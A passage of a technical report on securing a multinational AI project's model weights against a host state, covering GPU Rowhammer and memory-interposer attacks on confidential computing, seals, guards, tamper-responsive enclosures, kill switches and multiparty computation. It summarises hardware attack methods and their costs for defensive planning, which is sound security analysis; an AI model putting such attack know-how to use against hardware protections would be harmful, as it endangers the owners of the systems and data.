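A Rowhammer attack repeatedly accesses some memory cells until neighboring cells lose charge and their bits flip. The attacker only needs to run a program on the chip, without physical access to it. In 2026, three independent teams used Rowhammer to take over computers through their graphics cards. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* reports that one attack, GDDRHammer, flipped an average of 129 bits per memory bank, 64 times as many as an attempt in 2025.

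NVIDIA had recommended error-correcting code (ECC), which detects and repairs flipped bits. Sims reports in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that ECC slows the attacks but doesn't stop them. In August 2026, another attack, GPUThor, defeated ECC on several workstation GPUs and gained full control of a computer through an RTX A6000 card, according to The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

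All of these cards use GDDR6 memory. The H100 and B200 use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is built differently, and none of these attacks was shown to work on it. Sims writes that other GPUs and memory types "may also be susceptible", which is a reason to test data-center chips but not evidence that they are vulnerable.

Even if HBM turned out to be vulnerable, the host state would gain little from the known attacks. They let a program on the GPU take over the computer around it, which the host already controls. They would be more useful to an insider or a customer who could run their own code on the GPU, and the custodians can prevent that by approving a program that only performs inference. An attack might also corrupt the weights, since researchers have already used Rowhammer to make AI models less accurate.

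The attacks differ most in what the host needs and in whether the custodians can do anything about them from a distance:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Main result | What remote custodians can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Interposer on DDR4, about $1,000 | Intel attestation keys read from memory | Reject DDR4 machines |
| Battering RAM | Interposer on DDR4, under $50 | Intel enclave read, AMD attestation falsified | Reject DDR4 machines |
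| TEE.fail | Interposer on DDR5, under $1,000 | Any Intel report forged, GPU report borrowed | Accept only listed chips, which somebody must guard |
| DDRop | Interposer on DDR5, $159 in parts | Intel measurement forged, memory copied | Require the stronger integrity mode, which stops only the copying |
| Fabricked | Malicious motherboard firmware | AMD memory opened, attestation forged | Require patched firmware |
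| GPUThor | A program on a GPU with GDDR6 | Control of the surrounding computer | Approve no outside code and avoid GDDR6 cards |

### The makers as parties to the agreement

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that enclaves separate the party that runs a chip, the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. In the joint project, the host runs the chips and the nine states control the weights. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which secure the chips, are all American companies, so if the machines are also in the United States, the same government has power over both the operator and the chipmakers.

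A hardware maker could break its own enclaves without an interposer. The TEE.fail researchers had to steal a key that Intel had certified, but Intel could certify a new one for an ordinary computer. A maker could also sign firmware with a hidden flaw. According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, Intel decides when trusted components need replacing and signs the new versions, and users then rely on attestation to check that a machine has them. A maker could therefore preserve a weakness by not announcing it.

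The chip companies have strong reasons to refuse to help with a deliberate backdoor, because its discovery would damage their business around the world, but their government could order them to help. De Meulemeester and colleagues include physical access compelled by law enforcement or governments among the ways an interposer could get into a server, and a state could in principle also compel a company to provide a signature. It is uncertain how far American law would allow this. But Forethought's scheme is meant to survive the United States taking full control of the data centers, and a government willing to do that might not respect legal limits on what it can ask of a chip company.

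Putting the machines in another member state would help with only part of the problem. The United States could still compel the makers, though it would not have the machines. The new host, say Germany or Japan, would lack the makers' signing keys, but it wouldn't need them if it could use $159 of parts to attack the memory of the machines it held.

### Open designs

Outside experts can find flaws more easily if they can read the design, but Gu and colleagues could not read the design of NVIDIA's GPUs. Intel has let outsiders examine some of its software more closely. Neowin's *On Windows Patch day, Google helped Intel improve a major security feature* reports that Google's engineers spent five months in 2025 working with Intel on two features of the TDX module, the trusted firmware that manages confidential virtual machines. They found five vulnerabilities, which Intel has fixed, and 35 other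 weaknesses or possible improvements.

This is good evidence that inspection works, and it gives some idea of the labor involved. The review covered two features of one component, and the nine states would also need to examine the rest of the firmware, the GPU and every later update.

An open design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it, or prevent the maker from certifying a false key. To prevent false certification, the members would have to control the root keys themselves, for example by dividing the key that signs firmware among the nine custodians. They could do this with a chip made to their order. For existing NVIDIA chips, they would need the company's cooperation, and somebody would have to check that no other signing key still worked.

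### Inspecting a sample of chips

The members could check what the factory built by choosing chips at random, taking them apart and comparing them with the design. Sampling is effective against widespread tampering. Suppose the project has 10,000 GPUs and inspectors examine 100. If somebody had altered a tenth of the chips, the chance that the sample contained none of them would be about 0.9¹⁰⁰, or 3 in 100,000.

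The host needs only one altered server, however, because eight B200s can hold the whole model. The chance that none of those eight GPUs is in the sample is about

0.99⁸ = 92%.

The members would do better to inspect every chip in a small group of servers without destroying any, and release the weights only to those servers. The inspection might miss subtle changes inside the silicon, and it would have to continue for as long as the host could reach the machines. Neither approach would reveal a design flaw shared by every chip, or a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist.

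### Requiring attestations from several vendors

The custodians already need reports from two vendors, and Intel and NVIDIA offer one service that checks both. But a failure of either vendor's hardware can expose the weights, and the TEE.fail attack needed to break only Intel's. The two reports are therefore not independent protections for the same secret.

A separate security chip from a maker in another member state could confirm that a particular server was taking part in the key exchange. If the custodians required its signature, a forged report from another computer would no longer be enough. But the chip would not stop the host from attaching an interposer to the approved server or detect a backdoor in the processor next to it. Adding a second American vendor would give even less protection against the United States, which could compel both.

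Using hardware from several makers would be more useful for storing the custodians' shares. If no more than five of the nine states kept their shares on one maker's hardware, a flaw in that hardware could not expose the six shares needed to recover the key. But once the custodians released the key, the weights would still become readable on a single server, and either the maker of its processor or the maker of its GPUs could compromise them.

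## Guards, seals and tamper-responsive enclosures

To attach an interposer to a server's memory, somebody has to open the server. The other members could post guards to watch the machines, attach seals that show whether anyone has opened a machine, or build enclosures that erase the secrets inside when anyone breaks in. Guards and seals work best against a host that wants to cheat in secret. If the host seizes the site openly, only the enclosures can still protect the weights, and it is doubtful that existing ones would withstand an attack by a state.

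### Guards and cameras

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers how rival states could check one another's data centers. The draft assumes a covert adversary, which cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. Such a state is deterred when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating.

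Cankaya doubts that any seal or similar device will fully protect hardware against a highly capable state in the near future, and so assumes that cameras, sensors or vetted guards "of diverse backgrounds" watch the machines for as long as the machines are in service. They would continuously monitor the perimeter, everyone who enters, and every device a visitor touches. Sensors would also monitor for suspicious radio and acoustic signals. Inspectors would check only random samples of the seals and sensors.

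For the nine states, this suggests a mixed guard force and a rule that nobody enters the machine halls alone. At least one person in every pair should come from outside the host state. But a two-person rule is much weaker than the key threshold. The 6-of-9 key is meant to withstand five colluding states, while the host and one partner could supply both members of a pair and install an interposer in minutes. Requiring guards from six states at every entry would match the threshold but be expensive. Sending live video to all nine capitals would probably be cheaper, and a dishonest pair would then also have to fool the other seven states.

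The host can cut the video connection and blame a technical fault. Cankaya points out that if members treat every fault as a violation, false alarms will soon wreck the agreement, but if they accept every excuse, the cameras deter nobody. The members need to agree in advance on how to respond when the video cuts out. For example, inspectors from several states could examine every server the camera covered before the custodians renewed its permit to run the model.

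States have accepted resident foreign monitors before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors worked at the gates of a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors at a plant in Utah, until 2001. They checked what left the plants and had no power to hold the sites against the host's army. Foreign guards at a data center would also mainly observe and report.

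### Data centers built for Security Level 5

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels for AI systems in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to stop the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It calls for entry vestibules that prevent one person from slipping in behind another, shielded racks, a two-person rule, and a network with no outside connection. It focuses on measures, such as construction, that developers must start years ahead for SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029.

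The draft also places a physical limit on how fast data can leave the part of the network that holds the weights. If that limit were one megabit per second, copying 1 TB would take

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁶ bits per second = 8 million seconds, or 93 days.

The same line could carry about 11 GB of text a day, easily enough for a million 500-word answers. Such a line is a cheap and effective defense against hackers and remote insiders, but not against someone who can physically remove a disk.

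RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built SL5 sites for running trained models. The sites would use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, and would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND argues that developers can build such sites today with proven technology. A joint project could probably work within these restrictions if it only needed to serve a finished model.

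However, much of this work assumes that the operator and its government are on the same side. In Thiergart and colleagues' draft, the organization's own security chief accredits the facility, and the developer may need government help to vet its staff. IFP, an American think tank, proposes a national sprint to SL5 to protect "America's strategic AI assets". If the nine states adopted such a standard unchanged, the host would certify its own building and choose who could enter it. The members would need a joint body to do both.

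### Seals

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has relied on seals for decades. Its traditional metal seal is a small two-part cap. Technicians mark the inside of each cap with a unique pattern and photograph it before the seal is used. An inspector threads a wire through the fastening of a container, secures the ends inside the cap and snaps it shut. On a later visit, the inspector cuts the wire, fits a new seal and sends the old one to headquarters, where analysts compare the marks with the photograph.

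Inspectors can check fiber-optic seals faster. In one type, closing the seal randomly cuts some strands of a fiber-optic cable, and the remaining strands produce a light pattern that an inspector can photograph and compare on the spot. Electronic seals send light around a loop of fiber and record when anything interrupts it.

An attacker can try to open a seal and repair it, replace it with a copy, or leave it intact and enter through a hinge or a panel. Tampering with the reference photographs would also work. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that attackers can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but consider it difficult to tamper with a large fraction of a data center's accelerators (AI chips such as GPUs) without detection. This difficulty is more reassuring for a treaty that limits how much computing a state does than for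 joint control of weights, because one server can hold the whole model.

Still, seals would be useful in the period between inspection and key release. Inspectors could open a server, confirm that it contained no interposer, and seal it. The custodians would then release the key only if the seal was still intact when the server started. The seals should come from states other than the host, and their reference photographs should stay abroad. A site with 100,000 accelerators has 12,500 eight-GPU servers. With one seal per server and two minutes per seal, checking them all would take about 417 hours of work, which a small team could finish in a week or two.

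Seals don't stop a state that no longer minds being caught. In December 2002, North Korea broke the IAEA's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear site, then expelled the inspectors. The agency knew about the breach at once, but North Korea went on to extract plutonium from the site's fuel.

### Enclosures that erase their secrets

Banks and governments already use tamper-responsive devices called hardware security modules, which store cryptographic keys and compute with them internally. The American standard FIPS 140 has four levels of certification for these devices. Petrie and Aarne found four devices certified at the highest level, sold by IBM and Private Machines, and no public report of a successful attack on any of them. Researchers at Cambridge did extract a key from an older IBM model, but they used flaws in its software and did not breach the casing.

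A tamper-responsive enclosure typically has a conductive mesh around it. A sensing circuit measures the mesh's electrical resistance or capacitance, which changes if a drill or probe breaks a track. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltages and sudden changes in temperature. An attacker may chill memory chips because they then hold their contents longer after losing power, which leaves more time to read them. Several independent sensors should be able to trigger the response, so that an attacker can't disable the whole system by disabling one sensor.

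A battery keeps the sensors working when somebody disconnects the main power. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which losing battery power also triggers the tamper response, so an attacker can't get around the sensors by waiting for the battery to run down.

The response itself can be very fast if it only has to erase a key. Erasing the readable weights takes longer. Each GPU in the nine states' server holds about 125 GB of them, and overwriting that much at 3 TB per second, the memory speed Petrie and Aarne give for an H100, takes about 42 milliseconds. A GPU that encrypted its own memory would need to erase only the key. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes 75 operations per byte, so the work would use

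3 × 10¹² × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 11%

of an H100's computing power, unless the chip had dedicated circuits for it.

An alternative derives the key from the enclosure itself. Tiny manufacturing differences give each mesh its own electrical properties, which a circuit measures and converts into a key. This protection needs no battery, because damaging the mesh prevents the circuit from reproducing the key. But Petrie and Aarne warn that generating the key this way may take seconds, while some attacks require a response within about a millisecond. A key already in use is also held in ordinary circuits, so this method works best alongside active sensors.

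### The flexHEG design

The most developed proposal for putting AI chips in such enclosures is flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part study of it in 2025. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip, all its memory and a small auxiliary computer called the guarantee processor. Data entering or leaving the chip passes through this processor, which can read, block or encrypt it.

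The most useful rule for the nine states would be that weights can leave an enclosure only if they are encrypted so that only other approved flexHEG devices can decrypt them. The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if enough of the agreed parties sign them, which could mean six of the nine custodians. It can also require an update at set intervals, such as every three months, and stop the chip if none arrives.

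When the sensors detect an intrusion, the device wipes the secrets on both chips, including the private key with which it signs attestations. An attacker who opened the enclosure would therefore lose the means to forge that device's reports as well as the weights. Optionally, the response also destroys the AI chip. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this:

- Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through the chip, which engineers could add to existing designs.
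- Microscopic one-time switches spread through the chip could permanently disable it, but its designers would have to build them in.
- A thin layer of nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, could destroy the chip's surface. This is the most experimental method.

Whether the members need an automatic response depends on what they want to prevent. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough to check what a state has done with its chips, as long as inspectors can visit and misuse doesn't have to stop immediately. Enforcing a promise about future use requires an automatic response, because the state could otherwise break the device open and ignore the promise. Protecting weights also requires one, because an inspector who finds a broken seal a week later can't recall a stolen copy. Erasing the secrets is enough to protect the weights. Destroying the chips would serve a different purpose,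 denying the host the computing power.

With current hardware, a tamper-responsive mesh would have to surround the whole server, because the GPU's protection depends on the central processor's enclave, which interposers can attack. Enclosing only the GPUs would require chip makers to produce GPUs that decrypt the weights without the processor's help.

### Cost, time and unsolved problems

Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that buyers would tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2% in typical cases, 5% if regulation required the devices, and 20% with strong political support, though they don't give a price per device. They propose a development program of $10 million to $100 million and estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data-center accelerators would take 2 to 10 person-years, with deployment possible in one to three years. A full system might take two to four years if it proved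 easy to fit to existing hardware. If chip makers had to build it into new designs, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development.

The shorter estimates are for enclosures that reveal tampering. The nine states need an enclosure that could defeat an openly hostile state, but Petrie and Aarne treat that as a possible separate project and suggest that governments with classified knowledge of hardware security might be better placed to judge whether it is feasible.

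The researchers also became less optimistic about existing devices. In August 2024, Petrie and his coauthors wrote that it was unclear whether state attackers could compromise the best enclosures. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought state attackers probably could, at an unknown cost per device. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge. Makers of certified modules publish little about their physical defenses, so outsiders can't easily settle the question.

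The designer of an enclosure could leave a hidden weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest nesting two enclosures, each from a different bloc, or having each bloc build the enclosures for its rival's chips. In the nine-state project, the members outside the host state could build the enclosures. Those members have a strong incentive to make enclosures that the host can't open, though the host would want to check that they hadn't included a way to sabotage its machines.

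### A site with 100,000 accelerators

A hardware security module produces little heat, but Petrie and Aarne put a B200 GPU at up to 1,200 watts. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would release 120 megawatts through the walls of their enclosures. Petrie and colleagues calculated in 2024 that a 700-watt chip cooled through two centimeters of copper would run about 42°C hotter than the outside surface. A 1,200-watt chip of the same size would run 72°C hotter, which leaves very little margin. (The B200 spreads its heat over more silicon, so its figure would be lower.)

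Engineers could make the wall between the chip and the cooling plate much thinner, or let coolant pipes cross it. They could also keep a closed loop of liquid inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside, which avoids giving an attacker an open channel. Air-cooled servers need holes, and Petrie and Aarne suggest filling these with metallized foam that blocks any straight path for a probe. These solutions look feasible, but none has a tested design for a frontier server.

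Repairs may be harder to accommodate. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Applying that share to all the interruptions and scaling up to 100,000 accelerators gives about 42 hardware problems a day. Many would need only a restart or a new part outside the enclosure. If a quarter of the problems required a technician to open the enclosure, the site would have about ten openings a day.

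An enclosure's size determines how often it is opened. With ten openings a day across all enclosures, one around an eight-GPU server would be opened about once every three and a half years, and one around a 72-GPU rack about once every four and a half months. Larger enclosures are easier to design, but a successful attack on one reaches more chips.

Throwing away every faulty server unopened would mean losing about 29,000 accelerators a year, nearly a third of those at the site. Petrie and Aarne suggest instead including spare accelerators and leaving failed ones in place. If all the failures were in accelerators, a 72-GPU rack would need about eight spares to last three years on average. Power supplies, pumps and other parts that don't handle secrets could stay outside the enclosure.

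Some openings would remain, and each should follow a strict order:

1. The server stops its work, erases the weights and its keys, and proves to the custodians that it has done so.
2. Representatives of several states watch the technician open it, on camera.
3. They inspect the new part, destroy any removed part that might still hold data, and look for anything that doesn't belong.
4. They close the enclosure, test its sensors and fit new seals.
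5. The server creates new keys, and the custodians add its new identity to their list before releasing the data key to it again.

Opening an empty server is fairly harmless, so the custodians could delegate that decision to their staff on site. Readmitting it is more dangerous, because any interposer hidden in it would then be inside the protected space. Ten readmissions a day, each needing six approvals, would require 60 decisions a day. Governments would be tempted to automate them, and the host could then get an altered server readmitted without close scrutiny.

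False alarms add to this work. If each of the 12,500 server enclosures had a 1% chance of a false alarm per year, the site would average 125 a year. Inspectors would check each server and return it to service if the alarm only erased secrets, but if it destroyed the chips, the members would lose 1,000 accelerators a year.

### When the host seizes the site

The host could send in soldiers, expel the foreign guards and take over the building while the model is running. Its staff could then keep asking the model questions through the approved program without breaking anything, so the enclosures would detect no intrusion. The mesh prevents copying, but this use would end only when the enclave's permit expires.

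Expiry also limits how long the enclosures have to resist attack. If the keys and weights stayed in place, the host could keep the batteries charged and study the enclosures for years. With daily permits and a clock that the host can't slow, an enclosure has to withstand a state for only one day after the seizure, which is much more realistic than withstanding it indefinitely.

The host would still choose the day, and it could prepare. Cankaya warns that attackers can practice in secret on replicas until their method is reliable. They would also have many targets. If all 12,500 servers held a readable copy of the model, and an attack on each had an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of succeeding before the secrets vanished, the chance of at least one success would be

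1 − 0.9999¹²⁵⁰⁰ = 71%.

With only 100 such servers, it would be 1%. So the members could gain a lot by limiting how many machines in the host state hold the weights at any time, though this would also limit how many users the model could serve there.

After a successful erasure, the host has only encrypted files and its own key share. The other eight member states can still recover the model if a copy of the encrypted file survives outside the host state. Storing a copy in each member state takes only 9 TB in total. The project should send new copies whenever it saves an important checkpoint. Under an SL5 limit on outgoing data, it might have to move them on encrypted disks. Copies abroad would also protect against other disasters. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) reports that drones hit Amazon data centers in the Middle East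 in March 2026 and caused temporary outages.

Under Forethought's plan, an American seizure would leave the other eight with half the project's computing power to run the model on. In the simplified example, where all the machines are in one host state, a seizure would leave them with none.

### Kill switches

Forethought's proposal for kill switches in the hands of all the founding members doesn't specify whether one leader could act alone, or whether the switch would cut the power, erase the secrets or destroy the chips. These choices have very different consequences:

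| Effect of the switch | What it does to a host that has seized the site | Cost of a false trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Clears the weights from memory, if the host can't keep the power on | An outage and a new key release |
| Erase keys and weights | Leaves the host with encrypted files and working chips | An outage, inspections and a new key release |
| Destroy the chips | Also denies the host the computing power | The data center's accelerators |

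Letting any one state trigger the switch gives the strongest protection against the host but also makes accidents more likely. If each of the nine states had an independent 1% chance per year of triggering it by mistake or in bad faith, there would be an 8.6% chance each year that at least one did so, or about one year in 12. A thief who stole one state's trigger could also use it. Requiring four states to trigger it together would be more consistent with the rest of the scheme, because four can already block release of the key.

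Petrie and colleagues instead try to prevent remote triggering. The 2025 flexHEG overview keeps the tamper response completely separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, and the 2024 report requires that an attacker be unable to trigger it across many GPUs at once. They have good reason to be cautious, because a hidden fault in a remote destruct system could let a hostile state disable a whole fleet of accelerators with one message.

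A host that has planned a seizure will also cut the connection before a kill command can arrive. If the switch acted when messages stopped arriving, as an expiring permit does, a broken cable could trigger it. The members can accept that risk if the result is an erased key, which six of them can restore, but they should not accept it if the result is 100,000 destroyed chips. An expiring permit that erases the secrets already gives any four states a kill switch that works without a connection, and it is probably the safest form of Forethought's idea.

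## How multiparty computation runs a model that nobody holds

Multiparty computation (MPC) runs a model without a readable copy of the weights, whereas enclosures, guards and expiring permits all protect such a copy inside a server. Each custodian keeps a share of every weight on its own machines. The custodians do the model's arithmetic on these shares, exchanging messages as they go, and make only the answer readable.

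For multiparty computation, the simplified example has to change slightly so that each custodian has machines the host state can't reach. If all the machines were in the host state, the host could collect six shares from one site.

Most research on running AI models under MPC aims to protect the user's question, and often treats the model as public. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), for example, assumes public weights unless it states otherwise. MPC can also keep the weights secret. *Federated Inference* (Seo, Catak and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which several organizations split their models into shares and distribute them among the computing parties. But keeping the weights secret makes part of the computation more demanding.

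### Adding without messages

The simplest way to share a number for computation is additive sharing. The parties hold random-looking shares that add up to the secret, and, unlike in Shamir's scheme, recovering the secret requires every share. Using arithmetic modulo 97 again, two custodians could hold the input *x* = 5 as 60 and 42, because 60 + 42 = 102, which reduces to 5. They could hold the weight *w* = 7 as 20 and 84. A single share again reveals nothing about the secret.

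To add the two secrets, each custodian adds its own shares, without exchanging any messages. The first gets 80 and the second gets 126, which is 29 modulo 97. Those two results add up to 109, which is 12 modulo 97, the sum of the secrets. To multiply a secret by a public number, each custodian multiplies its own share by that number, again without exchanging messages.

If the weights were public, the custodians could therefore multiply secret data by a whole matrix of weights without communicating. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug-Target Interaction Prediction* (Pentyala, Golob and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this to predict how strongly a secret drug binds to a protein. For each prediction, its two servers do about 2.6 million multiplications on the secret data, all without communicating.

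The nine states can't use this shortcut because they have to hide both the weights and the numbers that pass through the model. Anyone who saw enough inputs and outputs of a weight matrix could work out the weights by solving simultaneous equations. For example, if a single weight turns an input of 5 into an output of 35, the weight must be 7.

### Multiplying with a Beaver triple

When both numbers are secret, the product of (*x*₁ + *x*₂) and (*w*₁ + *w*₂) contains the terms *x*₁*w*₂ and *x*₂*w*₁. Neither custodian can compute these terms alone, because each term combines one custodian's share with the other's. The standard solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses a triple of numbers prepared in advance: random *a* and *b*, and their product *c* = *ab*. Each custodian holds a share of all three numbers without knowing the numbers themselves.

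1. Each custodian subtracts its share of *a* from its share of *x*, and its share of *b* from its share of *w*.
2. The custodians exchange the results and add them up, which opens *d* = *x* − *a* and *e* = *w* − *b* to everyone.
3. Each custodian computes its share of *xw* = *c* + *db* + *ea* + *de*.

The formula works because *x* = *a* + *d* and *w* = *b* + *e*, and multiplying these out gives *ab* + *db* + *ea* + *de*. The last term, *de*, is public, so only one custodian adds it, as *FESC* (2026) notes.

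Take *x* = 5, *w* = 7, *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, so that *c* = 6:

| Number | Custodian 1's share | Custodian 2's share | Total modulo 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 60 | 42 | 5 |
| *w* | 20 | 84 | 7 |
| *a* | 50 | 49 | 2 |
| *b* | 90 | 10 | 3 |
| *c* = *ab* | 33 | 70 | 6 |
| *d* = *x* − *a* (opened) | 10 | 90 | 3 |
| *e* = *w* − *b* (opened) | 27 | 74 | 4 |
| *xw* | 30 | 5 | 35 |

The last row comes from

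Custodian 1: 33 + 3 × 90 + 4 × 50 + 3 × 4 = 515, which leaves 30,

Custodian 2: 70 + 3 × 10 + 4 × 49 = 296, which leaves 5.

Both custodians now know that *d* = 3 and *e* = 4, but they can't learn anything about *x* or *w* from these values, because *a* and *b* were random. The multiplication takes one round, meaning one exchange in which each party waits for the others' messages. Six custodians would follow the same steps with six shares of each number.

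### A matrix of weights

The method extends directly to matrices. Let *X* hold the data for a batch of tokens and *W* a layer's weights. The custodians prepare random matrices *A* and *B* of the same shapes, with *C* = *AB*, and open *D* = *X* − *A* and *E* = *W* − *B*. Then

*XW* = *C* + *DB* + *AE* + *DE*.

A matrix product still takes only one round, however large the matrices are.

The weights of a finished model don't change, so the custodians can open *E* once, keep it, and reuse *B* for every later question. They need a fresh *A* and a matching *C* each time. Reusing *E* saves a lot of communication. For a 10,000-by-10,000 weight matrix, *E* has 100 million entries, so at eight bytes per share each custodian sends 800 MB to open it. The data for one token has only 10,000 entries, or 80 KB. Preparing each new *C* still takes work with the whole of *B*, but the custodians can do that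 ahead of time.

The custodians can't reuse masks this way during training, because each step changes the weights. Suppose a training step changes *w* from 7 to 9 and the custodians reuse *b* = 3. They open *e* = 4 and then *e* = 6, so anyone can see that the weight rose by 2. Ma and colleagues forbid reusing a mask for the same reason. If the starting weights were known, a custodian could add up the changes and recover the finished model. The custodians therefore have to mask the weights afresh at every step. For the nine states' trillion-parameter model, each custodian has to send 8 TB per step.

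### One transformer layer

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of similar layers. Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers. The attention part of the layer combines information from different tokens. It multiplies each token's list by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then compares queries with keys to score how relevant the tokens are to one another, and uses the scores to average the values. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately.

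| Step | Calculation | Work on shares |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys and values | Data times weights | One round, with reusable weight masks |
| Attention scores | Queries times keys | One round, with fresh masks for both |
| Softmax | Turns scores into proportions that add up to 1 | Many rounds |
| Averaging | Proportions times values | One round, with fresh masks for both |
| Output of attention | Data times weights | One round, with reusable weight masks |
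| Feed-forward | Data times weights, GELU, then data times weights | One round per product, several for GELU |
| Normalization | Rescales each token's list to a standard spread | Several rounds |

The table leaves out rounding, which is needed after nearly every multiplication. MPC works with whole numbers, but weights and data have fractional parts, so MPC usually relies on fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number as a whole number of small units. With units of one hundredth, 1.50 becomes 150 and 0.25 becomes 25. Their product is 3,750, now in units of one ten-thousandth, so the custodians have to remove the last two digits to return to hundredths. Otherwise the numbers would soon exceed the modulus.

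Two parties can remove the extra digits with little extra work. In the system of Pentyala and colleagues, each server cuts them off its own share, which gives a slightly inexact result and very occasionally a badly wrong one. This method doesn't extend to six custodians, because six shares can add up to the secret plus zero to five times the modulus, and nobody knows which multiple it is. Cutting digits off each share separately therefore leaves an unknown error, and the custodians need extra messages to remove it.

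### Why the nonlinear steps need so many messages

Softmax, GELU and normalization are nonlinear, so the custodians can't compute them by applying the same function to each share. They have to cooperate even to find out whether a number is negative. If the numbers 49 to 96 stand for −48 to −1, then 92 means −5. A custodian that holds the share 60 can't tell whether the secret is positive or negative, because the secret is 5 if the other share is 42 and −5 if the other share is 32.

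The traditional solution converts the shares into shares of individual bits and adds them up bit by bit, carrying as in ordinary addition. Each carry depends on the one before, so a 64-bit number takes about 64 rounds. More sophisticated circuits need fewer rounds but require sending more data.

GELU is a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. MPC systems usually replace it with several polynomials, each for a different range of inputs. The custodians need comparisons to select the range and multiplications to evaluate the polynomial, without learning which range the input falls in. *Nimbus* (2024) attributes the high communication of earlier systems to the high-degree polynomials and high-precision numbers they needed to keep the model accurate.

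According to *SecDTD* (2026), secure systems typically split softmax into exponentials and a division by their sum, and normalization needs the reciprocal of a square root. Softmax programs usually find the largest score first to keep the exponentials from becoming too large. Custodians can run this search as a knockout tournament, which takes ten stages for 1,024 scores. Each comparison in Pentyala and colleagues' system takes three rounds, so the search takes 30 rounds before custodians compute the first exponential.

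Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) point out in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that nonlinear steps take most of the effort under MPC, whereas matrix products do on an ordinary computer. Most researchers have therefore tried to simplify the nonlinear steps. The nine states would have an advantage because they are training their own model and could choose functions that suit MPC from the start. Pentyala and colleagues did this with a small model of about 800,000 parameters, designed to need few comparisons. It still needs 12,624 per prediction.

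### Function secret sharing and its dealer

The main alternative for nonlinear steps is function secret sharing, which hides a function instead of a number. A dealer splits the function into two keys. Two servers each apply one key to the same public input, and their results add up to the function's value.

Since the input has to be public, the servers mask it first. Suppose *x* is a number from 0 to 7 and they want to know whether it is below 4. The dealer picks a random mask, say 3, and writes a table of eight answers indexed by the masked input, *x* + 3 modulo 8. Entries 3 to 6 are 1, because they correspond to *x* = 0 to 3, and the others are 0. The dealer then splits every entry into two random shares and gives one to each server. If *x* is 6, the servers reveal the masked input, 1, and each looks up its share of entry 1. The shares might be 58 and 39, which add up to 97, or 0 modulo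 97, so *x* isn't below 4. Each server sees only its own shares, so neither knows the answer or where the ones are in the table.

A table for 63-bit numbers would need 2⁶³ entries, so real schemes use a tree of pseudorandom numbers to compress each server's column into a key of about one kilobyte. The servers then obtain shares of a number's sign after one round of communication, and each does the rest of the computation alone.

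In exchange, the servers need a very large supply of keys, because each key works only once. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites 17.1 GB of one-time material for a single 128-token query to BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, and 256 GB for LLaMA2-7B, which has seven billion parameters.

The servers also have to trust the dealer to prepare the keys correctly and not collude with either of them. The dealer never sees the weights, but it knows every mask. If it also supplies the Beaver triples, it knows *B*. Every custodian knows *E*, and *W* = *E* + *B*, so the dealer and any one custodian could recover the whole model. In the small example, they would add 4 and 3. A dealer can also spoil the results on its own. If it gave out shares of *c* = 7 instead of 6, the product would come out as 36. Such a dealer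 is unacceptable for a project that is supposed to withstand five colluding states.

Xue and colleagues propose to put the dealer in a protected module beside each server's GPU, where it would create the keys. These modules have access to the secret inputs, and the design doesn't cover physical attacks. The proposal would bring back the dependence on hardware that MPC is meant to remove. The two servers can also generate the keys jointly without a dealer, but this takes a round of communication for every level of the tree. These compact keys are for two parties, so function secret sharing would suit a project that entrusted its model to two independent servers better than one that requires six states.

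### Why cheap protocols don't fit a 6-of-9 rule

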